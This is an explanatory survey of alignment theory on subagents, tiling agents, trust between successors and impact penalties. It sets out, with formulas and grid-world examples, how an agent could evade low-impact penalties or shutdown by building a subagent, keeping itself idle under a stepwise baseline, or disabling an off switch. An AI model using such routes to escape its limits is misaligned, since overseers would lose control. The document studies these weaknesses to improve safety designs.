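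Since a split always exists, finding one gives no information about what is inside a neural network. Lee and colleagues say that the parts need not be interpretable by humans or match any circuit in a trained model.

Requiring every part to gain is more restrictive. Parts that differ only slightly from the whole can't all strictly gain. If a distribution can be split so that every part strictly gains, so can every sufficiently similar distribution. A gain for an agent also doesn't guarantee a gain for its own parts. For example, a person might benefit from joining a productive group while the part of her that wants to sleep is worse off.

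The paper applies this model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a good trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. Suppose training gives more weight to a benevolent component while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same. If only one component opposes the benevolent one, and no component on the benevolent side loses weight, then the opposing component must gain weight. This result depends heavily on the behaviour staying almost the same. If training can change the behaviour more, it can strengthen the benevolent component without also strengthening the opposing one.

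### Hierarchical agency

Jan Kulveit leads a research group that studies systems made up of humans and AIs (interview in Filan 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), written as a conversation with the language model Claude, he calls for a general theory of agents, such as corporations and states, that are composed of other agents. He compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict but had no common mathematics for it.

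Kulveit wants a theory that uses the same kind of mathematical object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory he wants would also represent goals and beliefs, and describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the larger agent gains agency by reducing its members' agency. He thinks Cartesian frames come close to this but are better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals.

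Logarithmic pooling meets the first requirement, since a pool of distributions is another distribution. It handles goals and beliefs less well because it represents both with one distribution, so an agent that expects rain looks the same as one that wants rain.

Kulveit decides whether a group is an agent by asking whether attributing beliefs and desires to it helps predict its behaviour. A corporation usually passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre usually doesn't. A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* proposed a more formal test, in which a choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each player's choice passes the test, because tossing could be the best option against an opponent who would anticipate any fixed choice. Their joint choice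 fails, because no utility function ranks an even mixture of the four results above the best of them.

Another commenter asked whether only the top agent's alignment matters in the end. Kulveit replied that the higher level need not be the more powerful one. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has some agency of its own, but not much. This is compatible with Cartesian frames, in which a subagent can never ensure more than the larger agent can. A student does many things that are not part of the society's choices, and only her part in its decisions is a subagent of the society in Garrabrant's sense.

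The same commenter doubted that components are usefully seen as agents. The commenter thought the model fits a single human mind poorly and is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter also expected the first generally intelligent AI systems to have components with different abilities and tendencies, and few of those components to behave much like agents. Kulveit expects such a system to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. The mathematics can't settle whether the components are agents, since both committees and pools can describe systems that have no agents inside them. Evidence would have to come from studying the components, for instance from finding that one keeps pursuing its own goal when circumstances change.

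### From components to created subagents

A component that can affect the world only through the larger agent doesn't escape that agent's limits. If A can use only a fixed number of computer cycles, no part of A can use more. For this kind of subagent to be relevant to escape, the theory would need to include facts that committees and pools leave out.

One is *origin*, since a committee's utilities are the same whether its members met by chance or one of them built the other.

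A theory would also need to represent control. In a logarithmic pool, a member's weight measures its influence on the joint result, but not whether that member can change what another member wants or does. Control matters because A can evade a limit on its own abilities only by giving up some control of B.

*Independence* is whether a subagent can continue after the larger agent stops. A department ends when its company dissolves, but a former employee can take the same project elsewhere. The pool describes only the action that its members produce together, so it can't show whether B would continue alone after someone switches off A.

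A component could gain this independence by getting the larger agent to build a separate machine that pursues the component's goal. Another component might veto the plan, but the contract argument suggests that it could trade its veto away. This is a concern for any safety design that depends on one component continuing to refuse, including a shutdown design built from two negotiating components.

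The committee and pool definitions also miss the most likely kind of created subagent, one that A builds to pursue A's own goal. If two committee members have identical preferences, removing one doesn't change the committee's choices, so the duplicate doesn't add to the order dimension. Lee and colleagues prove that replacing a pool member with identical copies that split its weight leaves the pool unchanged. But in the grid world, a second robot with exactly A's goal can reach the blue button without being bound by A's limit.

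## Successor agents and the problem of trusting them

Assembling a second robot is one way for A to get a robot onto the blue button. Like stepping east, it is an action that A can judge by how likely it makes the goal. The same standard applies when A rewrites its own program or decides today what it will do tomorrow. A *successor* is an agent that A builds, or turns itself into, to carry on its goal.

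Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the problem of choosing a trustworthy successor *robust delegation* in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on. The original agent, A, has all the power in the sense that it decides exactly what its successor, B, will be like, but B also has power over A in that it may be far more intelligent. Demski and Garrabrant see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares A's goal and keeping A's own goal the same over time, since A's future self is just another part of A's surroundings.

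Delegation saves work only if A doesn't have to foresee everything B does. Someone visiting a new city, for example, may plan the driving route beforehand, but not every step. *Vingean reflection* means trusting B to apply its intelligence to A's goal without being able to predict exactly what B will do. Standard decision theory can't model this because it assumes that agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs. If A knew that B would choose the best action, A would also know which action that was.

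### Agents that act on proofs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models this kind of trust with agents that reason by formal proof. A *tiling* agent approves building agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the design can repeat across generations like tiles on a floor.

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that can express arithmetic and the relevant facts about the grid. G is A's goal, and c ⇒ G is the claim that action c leads to G. □P means that P has a proof in T. A follows this rule:

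take action c only if □(c ⇒ G).

Suppose A can build an agent B with the same goal, theory and rule. Before doing so, A must prove that building B leads to G. It might try to reason as follows.

1. B takes an action only after proving that the action leads to G. A can verify this by reading B's program.
2. A doesn't know which action B will take, because that depends on what B later sees and works out. A therefore needs an argument that covers every action c open to B.
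3. For each c, A has to get from "c ⇒ G has a proof" to "c ⇒ G is true". This requires a proof in T of □(c ⇒ G) → (c ⇒ G).
4. By Löb's theorem, if T can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then T can prove P itself. In symbols, if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P, where ⊢ means "proves".
5. Putting c ⇒ G in place of P, we find that T would have to prove c ⇒ G for every c, even if c is smashing the button. A theory that proves only truths can't do that, so it can't supply the proof A needs.

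This is the *Löbian obstacle*. A relies on proofs in T for everything it does, but it can't approve another agent that does the same.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L had a proof. T could check that proof, so T would prove both L and the fact that L has a proof, which together imply P. A proof of L would therefore lead to a proof of P, and we have assumed that a proof of P would make P true. So if L has a proof, P is true. This conditional is equivalent to L, so we have proved L, and P follows.

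If P is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time, so the obstacle applies to agents with limited computing power too.

The obstacle doesn't protect against subagents, because it stops only agents that insist on proof. People build machines every day without one, and an agent A can likewise build B because B will probably succeed.

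### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give A a stronger theory than B has. Given a theory T₀, T₁ adds an axiom, for every statement P, that P is true if T₀ proves it. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can then approve one that uses T₄, because T₅ has an axiom, for every P, that P is true if T₄ proves it, and T₄ can't prove all of these statements about itself.

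This chain runs out, since an agent with T₀ can't approve any successor that reasons by proof. Each generation also has a weaker theory than its maker, although the usual reason for building a successor is to get a more capable agent. An agent that keeps its own goal is also its own successor, so one that started with T₃₆₅ and had to approve its future self every day would run out of theories in a year.

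A could instead require only a proof that B follows A's rule and builds only agents that follow it too, which A can get from B's program. But A would then approve B without a proof that B will reach the goal, and B's descendants could never adopt a better logic.

If agents trust their equals without a reason, they run into the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose A wants someone to press the blue button at some point. Today A reasons that its future self has the same goal and does only what leads to it, so waiting until tomorrow also leads to the goal. It reasons the same way every day, so nobody ever presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant say such agents tend to be consistent but unsound.

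Some researchers are still looking for a better rule for proof-based agents. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program can't prove itself safe, because it would have to show that whatever it can prove safe really is safe. A small change to the rule lets the program trust itself, at least in this simple setting.

### Trust without proof

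*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its agents maximise expected value and don't need to prove that a successor will succeed. One agent *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Trust is relative to a particular set of possible modifications. A design tiles if the agent at each moment trusts itself at later moments.

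Many familiar kinds of agent don't tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45, while refusing is worth nothing. So the agent would gain by rewriting itself before the toss, as Sally the satisficer would before her game show.

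*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this incentive. An agent that follows UDT does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations, so it pays the $10.

In UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is "fair", meaning that results depend only on how the agent behaves. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in a particular programming language. In such a world, any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative that doesn't. For example, instead of rewiring its circuits, a robot could pretend to do so and then behave as if it had.

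They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust anyone. It settles every later choice in advance with a single calculation, which a powerful agent could not realistically do. They therefore turn to Dai's earlier version, UDT 1.0, in which the agent works out each action separately.

An agent of this kind can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. Both times it knows the rules and whether this is the first or second choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the other choice is red with probability q, whatever it does now, then the expected value of pressing red is $5q and that of pressing green is $10(1 − q). It presses red whenever q is above two thirds, so it can end up with $5 when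 it could have had $10.

Demski and colleagues have to rule out such traps by assumption. They also assume that each self-modification changes exactly one later choice and can't force further modifications. Their argument has five steps, in which m is an action by which A modifies itself now, f is the later action that m forces, and u is the value of the outcome.

1. In a fair world, m is worth the same as only pretending to do m now and then taking f later anyway.
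2. This is worth no more than the best available pair of actions, one now and one later, where the one now doesn't modify A.
3. A expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later action to a calculation of the best pair, even though it doesn't know which action the calculation will select.
4. Since there are no coordination traps, A's later self will choose the same action when it works out its choice separately.
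5. A knows that its later self will follow UDT, so leaving the choice to that self is what will happen without any modification.

Therefore

E(u | m) ≤ max E(u | a), taken over the actions a that don't modify A.

Agent A doesn't have to predict its own later action, which is progress towards Vingean reflection. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant could report such progress only for limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

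The third step is the most demanding because A must accurately estimate, or overestimate, how good its later action will be before knowing what the action is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before choosing it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The inequality allows ties, so A might still modify itself when it has nothing to gain or lose. Demski and colleagues describe all their results as "mathematical sketches".

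The theorem has a more serious limitation for created subagents. The modifications it covers replace one of A's own future actions with another that A could have taken, so the model excludes a separate robot B that acts alongside A and can do things A can't. Fairness may also fail. If designers penalise A, but not B, for walking to the button, the same behaviour gets a different score depending on who does it, and A may well prefer to hand the task to B.

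A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that self-modifications form a separate class and always work as intended. Demski writes in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026) that every action in the new model has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement. In his working notes (abramdemski, 2025), he traces the paper to Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of a UDT agent might communicate with one another.

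*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and unreviewed draft that had appeared by June 2026, tries to weaken the assumption about estimating later actions. If A's estimate is too low by at most ε, then a self-modification can look at most ε better than no modification. This bound is easy to check because the original proof uses the assumption only once. The draft also claims that, under further conditions, the average error tends to zero as the agent learns.

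Even if that claim is correct, a small average error may not be enough. An agent's average error would tend to zero even if it kept making a large error in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever. One of those errors could be disastrous if it led to a permanent modification. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good permanent modifications are from experience, because it never sees all their consequences.

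UDT has its own drawback, since the agent always judges its options by its initial beliefs. The LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, acknowledges that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". If an agent has limited computing power, its initial beliefs can be almost arbitrary, because it hasn't had time to think. Demski and colleagues conjecture that better rules for such beliefs would lead to more realistic theorems. On the MATS mentoring programme's page about his research, *Abram Demski*, he writes that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

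### Passing on the goal

Even if A could trust B's reasoning completely, it would still have to give B the right goal. This is harder with a newly built agent than with A's own future self, and A may not be able to write out its goal exactly.

Suppose A fits B with a device that scores results by A's standards. If B tries to get high scores, it has a reason to tamper with the device. If B instead uses the device to score each plan's expected outcome before acting, the device also evaluates any plan to tamper with it and gives that plan a low score. Demski and Garrabrant favour the second design, though the device must still represent the goal correctly.

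If B handles only part of the task, A must also ensure that B's work serves the whole task. For example, an agent that builds houses might create a subagent to build stairs. If the subagent cares only about stairs, it may fill the house with them. It should care about stairs only as part of a house, but designing it to do so is difficult without giving it the whole task.

An agent may build a successor that shares its goal but not its restraint in pursuing it. A *quantilizer* ranks a trusted range of actions and picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent instead of taking the very best. If A is a quantilizer and overrates actions in the trusted range by 0.001 on average, it overrates its chosen action by at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 in expectation. This protects A from extreme actions that score well only because of a flaw in the scoring. But Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer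 has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. If building a maximiser is among the best 1 per cent of actions, A may well build one, and that maximiser would lack this protection.

### Doing without a definition of subagents

If A judges every action by its expected result, nobody has to decide whether B is a subagent. Building a robot, persuading an employee and rolling a boulder are all actions with consequences. A only needs to know where the boulder is likely to go, not whether it "could" have turned. The same applies if A restricts its own later actions, since adopting the restriction is also an action.

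A has to know what would happen if it took actions that it won't take, and this can go wrong when A reasons about itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 would pay more, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5, and P would be true. The part about the $10 would hold trivially, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Since a proof of P would make P true, P has a proof by Löb's theorem. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. An agent that evaluated successors this way might reject a good one for an equally bad reason.

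Successful tiling would preserve whatever goal A has, good or bad. A machine whose only goal is staples can have good reason to trust a successor with the same goal. Whether people have reason to trust either machine is a separate question, which Demski and colleagues equate with the problem of aligning AI with human interests.

A limit on A, or a requirement to accept shutdown, carries over to A's successors only if it is part of A's goal. Even then, a limit may not work as intended. Suppose A's goal is to maximise u − k·n, where n is the number of computer cycles A uses and k is the penalty for each cycle. If A builds an agent B with exactly this goal, n still refers to A's cycles, so B can use as many cycles as it likes and has a reason to keep A idle.

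Designers could let n stand for all the cycles used anywhere in the world. A would then gain nothing by shifting its computing to B, but it would gain by switching off other people's computers. To avoid this, they could penalize A only for cycles beyond those the world would have used without A. An impact penalty likewise compares the actual world with the world as it would have been if A had done nothing.

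## Which impact penalties still bind when a subagent exists

Armstrong and Levinstein write the goal of an agent with an impact penalty as

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the agent's impact, and μ sets how heavily the impact counts. They recommend a u with an upper limit that the agent can nearly reach without great difficulty. An agent with an unlimited u could accept an enormous R in exchange for an even larger gain at its task.

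Designers then have to choose how to measure change and which world to measure it against. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), researchers studying side effects typically set a baseline, often the world in which the agent takes no action, and penalise departures from it. Both choices affect whether the penalty still limits A once A has created B.

### Three penalties

Armstrong and Levinstein's own proposal is known as *twenty billion questions*. It describes the world by a vast number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds in which every variable has the same value belong to the same cell. With X again for the event that the system is switched on, the penalty is

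R = max |P(c | X) − P(c | ¬X)|, taken over all cells c.

Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. A whole county's electricity use could serve as a variable, but the system's own use would be a bad choice because it changes as soon as someone switches the system on. They intend the penalty to stop a system before it begins any sweeping change. A system that already controlled the world could set the variables to any values it liked.

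The formula has a weakness as written. With billions of variables, each single cell is extremely improbable whether or not the system runs. The largest difference in probability can therefore be tiny even if the system changes nearly everything. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions, and one can compare the variables directly instead. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, take the expected size of the largest gap:

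R = E[max |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)|], taken over all variables i,

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and φᵢ(s) is the value of variable i in state s. The choice of variables still depends on what people care about. Naiff and Goel give the example of an AI system that shifts the Earth's balance very slightly, which within a billion years alters the orbits of the planets. If the penalty counted displaced mass, the death of every human would hardly register beside this.

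*Relative reachability* measures options that the agent has lost. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from state s to another state y:

Reach(s; y) = max E[γᴺ], taken over the agent's policies.

N is the number of steps the agent needs, and γ is the discount for each step of delay. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss over all n states:

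d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0), summed over all states y.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because any irreversible change would then receive the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase would be penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Suppose a robot can break vases but not mend them, there are three vases, and a state records only which of them are whole. Under relative reachability with γ = 1, breaking one vase makes four of the eight states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875. The penalty does level off as more vases break, though. With a hundred vases, breaking the first ten would already bring it to 0.999.

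*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with goals. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals in addition to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for goal i after action a, meaning the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The penalty is

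Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals i.

Turner and colleagues divide this penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiply it by a weight λ, and subtract the result from the task reward. Suppose doing nothing would leave the agent with attainable utilities of 4 and 6 for two auxiliary goals, and some action would change these to 5 and 3. The penalty is 1 + 3 = 4, and dividing it by 4 + 6 = 10 gives 0.4. With λ = 0.67, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.27.

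The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects in small grid worlds. Their explanation is that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others. Wrecking a factory's equipment, for instance, makes it harder to produce every kind of widget.

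Because of the absolute value bars, the formula also penalizes the agent for becoming *more* able to achieve a goal. Turner and colleagues included gains because of shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, escaping it would make the agent more able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the escape. In their grid with an off switch, the agent disabled the switch when penalized only for losses but left it alone when also penalized for gains.

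All three penalties need a weight. The obvious way to find one is to start with a weight so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues think this reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might do nothing through a million small reductions, then go straight to unsafe behaviour at the next one.

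### Baselines and rollouts

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid representing a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish travels towards a hungry customer who will eat it at the end of the belt. Eating the dish would permanently change the world from its starting state. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the dish off the belt, although they could have reached their own goal just as quickly without touching it.

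The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop it. In another grid, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. Naiff and Goel point out that some offsetting is welcome, since a robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries should also close it.

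The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at only the last step. The agent is then penalized for saving the vase only once, when it earns the reward for doing so, so it has no reason to undo the rescue.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase *on* the belt. One step later the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, doing nothing at the last step would no longer have saved it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. Designers compare a rollout in which the agent takes the action and then stays idle with one in which it is idle from the beginning. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences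 over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones, while Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time.

An example from *Conservative Agency* shows how much rollouts can increase a penalty. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and γ is 0.9. The agent's attainable utility is 10 if it disables the switch now and 9 if it does nothing now, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1. A rollout continues the inaction until the shutdown happens, which makes the penalty much larger.

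Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, a moment of inaction leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

### Penalties that refer to the agent

A penalty is *indexical* if it depends on which agent it applies to, just as what "I" or "here" refers to depends on who says it. Relative reachability and attainable utility are indexical, because they measure what A can reach or achieve. Twenty billion questions is not indexical, because it uses variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, which has the same value whether A, B or something else caused it.

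In the grid world, one variable could record whether anyone has pressed the red button, and it would change if either robot pressed the button. The boulder example's penalty on A's ability to reach that button quickly is indexical.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task approach, a descendant of relative reachability, protect possible futures, but only "the agent's own options". A person's loss of options therefore counts only to the extent that the agent's options shrink too.

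Baselines can also refer to A. The stepwise baseline depends on A's last action, so it changes as A acts. The inaction baseline is a history in which A never acted, so A's actions can't change it.

### Excess power

In 2020, Armstrong worked out what happens to indexical penalties when A has created B. His result is about the penalty formulas and holds whatever B is made of.

Krakovna and colleagues had already put relative reachability and attainable utility into one general form. With the sign reversed, so that a positive difference means a gain for A, it is

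D(s; s′) = Σ wₖ f(Vₖ(s) − Vₖ(s′)), summed over k.

Each k is a state to reach or an auxiliary goal to pursue, and Vₖ(s) is the best value that A can attain for k from state s. The weights wₖ are positive. The function f turns a difference in value into a penalty. Relative reachability uses f(x) = max(−x, 0), which penalizes only losses, and attainable utility uses f(x) = |x|, which penalizes both losses and gains.

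Armstrong uses the inaction baseline. B does not exist in the baseline world, because A did nothing there, so Vₖ(s′) is a fixed number. In the actual world, B's program determines how B responds to A. If A follows policy π, B follows a policy σ(π). Write vₖ(s, π, ρ) for the value that results when A follows π and B follows ρ. The *excess power* of an agent or a pair is how far it could raise the value above the baseline:

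excess power of A = max vₖ(s, π, σ(π)) − Vₖ(s′), taken over A's policies π;

excess power of the pair = max vₖ(s, π, ρ) − Vₖ(s′), taken over all combinations of π and ρ.

The pair's excess power is never smaller than A's, because the pair can choose every combination of π and σ(π) that A can produce, as well as all other combinations of policies. In Cartesian frames, A with a programmed B is what remains of the pair after a commitment. If A can steer B into the best joint plan, the two quantities are equal and A is penalized in full for what B makes possible. They differ when B's program prevents A from doing so.

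Designers would like to limit the pair's penalty, which uses the same formula with the pair's excess power in place of A's. They cannot write it into A's reward because that would require identifying B. Armstrong therefore asked when limiting A's penalty also limits the pair's, even if B is unspecified. He found that the answer depends only on f.

### Losses extend to the pair and gains do not

If f penalizes lost ability, its value falls or stays the same as excess power rises. The pair has at least as much excess power as A, so for every k the pair's value of f is no larger than A's. The penalty sums these values with positive weights, so the pair's penalty is at most A's, and the pair stays within any limit that A does. For example, if the baseline value is 0.50, A alone could attain 0.30, and the pair could attain 0.45, then the loss penalty is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for the pair.

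If f penalizes gained ability, the inequality reverses. Suppose the baseline is again 0.50, A alone could attain 0.50, and the pair could attain 0.90. The gain penalty is 0 for A and 0.40 for the pair, so A's penalty does not reflect the pair's large gain in power.

Part of the gain penalty still binds. The value that A and B actually produce for a goal cannot exceed the most A could attain, because the policy A follows is one of the policies available to it. If A could attain at most 0.50 for a goal, the pair's actual behavior has an expected value of at most 0.50 for that goal, even though the pair could attain 0.90 if both robots pursued it. A penalty on gained ability therefore restrains only what the pair actually does. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong described the remaining rule as "make sure you never increase these rewards", whereas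 the original rule forbade A to gain the power to increase them.

Attainable utility combines the two cases, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The invented figures below cover three auxiliary goals, each with weight 1.

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Best that A could attain | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| Best that the pair could attain | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 | |
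| Loss penalty for A | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Loss penalty for the pair | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Gain penalty for A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gain penalty for the pair | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Attainable utility penalty for A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Attainable utility penalty for the pair | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

A's penalty is 0.30, although the pair's abilities have changed by 0.90. For a single goal, such as goal 2, A's penalty can also be higher than the pair's, so A's attainable utility penalty can either underestimate or overestimate the pair's. Only the part that penalizes losses also applies to the pair.

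Armstrong commented that when a subagent exists, attainable utility roughly turns into twenty billion questions, since both restrict what actually happens in the world. This comparison overstates how much attainable utility restricts. Suppose an idle A would leave some auxiliary goal at 0.10, but could have raised it to 0.50 by trying. The baseline value is 0.50, because Vₖ(s′) is the best that A could attain. A and its subagent can therefore raise the goal from 0.10 to 0.50 in practice without any penalty for a gain, whereas a variable in twenty billion questions would register the whole change. Armstrong and Levinstein also wanted millions or billions of variables, chosen so that any expansion would disturb them, while Turner and colleagues used about thirty random goals.

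Twenty billion questions fits the same scheme with a simpler result, because the value φᵢ(s) depends only on the state, not on a choice of policy. The value is therefore the same for A as for the pair. Under the inaction baseline, this makes the two penalties equal, so A gains nothing by acting through B, even if B is fully independent of A. The penalty misses any effect that none of the variables reflects, but it would also miss that effect if A acted alone.

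The theorem compares penalties once B exists, but does not show that A could create B. Armstrong argued separately that a suitable subagent can sometimes be made without penalty. Naiff and Goel accept his conclusion and regard subagents as a symptom of a more general problem, since A might instead persuade a person to act for it. The formulas also cover that case, because a persuaded person is a second chooser whose policy ρ depends on what A does.

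### When A only does nothing

The extension result for losses holds only with a fixed baseline. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, B can neutralise all three penalties, including the twenty billion questions penalty.

Every impact penalty of this kind measures some distance between the actual state s and the baseline state s′, and the distance from a state to itself is zero. Under the stepwise baseline, s′ is the state that would have followed if A had taken the action ∅ at the last step. If A did take ∅, then s and s′ are the same state, and the penalty is zero however the distance is calculated. For attainable utility, one can see this by putting ∅ in place of a:

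Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = 0.

Suppose B installs lamps at the South Pole that raise the night-time brightness by 5 units each turn, while A stands still. After ten turns, the brightness is 50 units above the inaction baseline, the world in which A never acted. The stepwise baseline compares the result of A's latest action with what would have happened if A had done nothing that turn. Since A did nothing, B installs its lamps in both cases and the difference is zero on every turn. B can therefore pursue the task without restriction, as long as A remains able to do nothing.

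The argument assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. When outcomes are partly random, the two states can differ even if A did nothing. The distance between them then partly measures how random the environment is, as *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes, and it gives no more information about B than before.

Turner and colleagues listed the zero penalty for inaction as an advantage of their baseline. It is an advantage for an agent that works alone, because its inaction causes nothing. But once B is at work, a lot can happen while A does nothing. Adjusting the penalty's weight λ doesn't help, because λ times zero is still zero.

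Rollouts change the calculation only for the step at which A creates B. One rollout from that step contains B and the other does not, so A may be penalized for what B will later do. This was the basis of Krakovna's reply to Armstrong. On every later turn, both rollouts contain B and an idle A, so they cancel. Armstrong concluded that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when A creates B. His results for the inaction baseline then apply from that point, including the failure to restrain gained ability.

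### Armstrong's summary

*Subagents and impact measures*, which collects the results of a series of posts from February 2020, classifies penalties by whether they are indexical and by what f penalizes. Leaving rollouts aside, this classification gives the following results for the three penalties.

| Penalty | What A pays for | With the stepwise inaction baseline | With the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
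| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Neutralised | Still binds |
| Relative reachability | A's lost abilities | Neutralised | Still binds |
| Attainable utility | A's lost and gained abilities | Neutralised | Mostly neutralised |

"Mostly" reflects the two restraints that survive: the pair cannot become too weak, and it cannot actually push the auxiliary goals too high.

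Armstrong adds that the difference between relative reachability and attainable utility technically comes from f, which determines whether a penalty counts gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues had treated f as a separate choice and tested both versions with each measure. An attainable utility penalty that counted only losses would extend to the agent and subagent together, while a relative reachability penalty that also counted gains would not. Armstrong nevertheless thinks the results damage the spirit of attainable utility much more, because it was supposed to control an agent by limiting its power, and a subagent largely removes that limit. Relative reachability was supposed to make sure the agent kept enough power to reach many states, and a subagent leaves that requirement in place. For low impact, he would have preferred the limit on gaining power to survive instead.

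A commenter suggested that, if A could observe everything, auxiliary goals of the form "be in state y" could fix attainable utility by making it resemble relative reachability. But this changes only Vₖ. The function f would still be |x|, and its penalty for gains would still not extend to the subagent. A reply under the post made the same point, saying that both penalties have the same formal problem with excess power, but that attainable utility is meant to keep power low and relative reachability is meant to keep it high.

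### Trade-offs with the experiments

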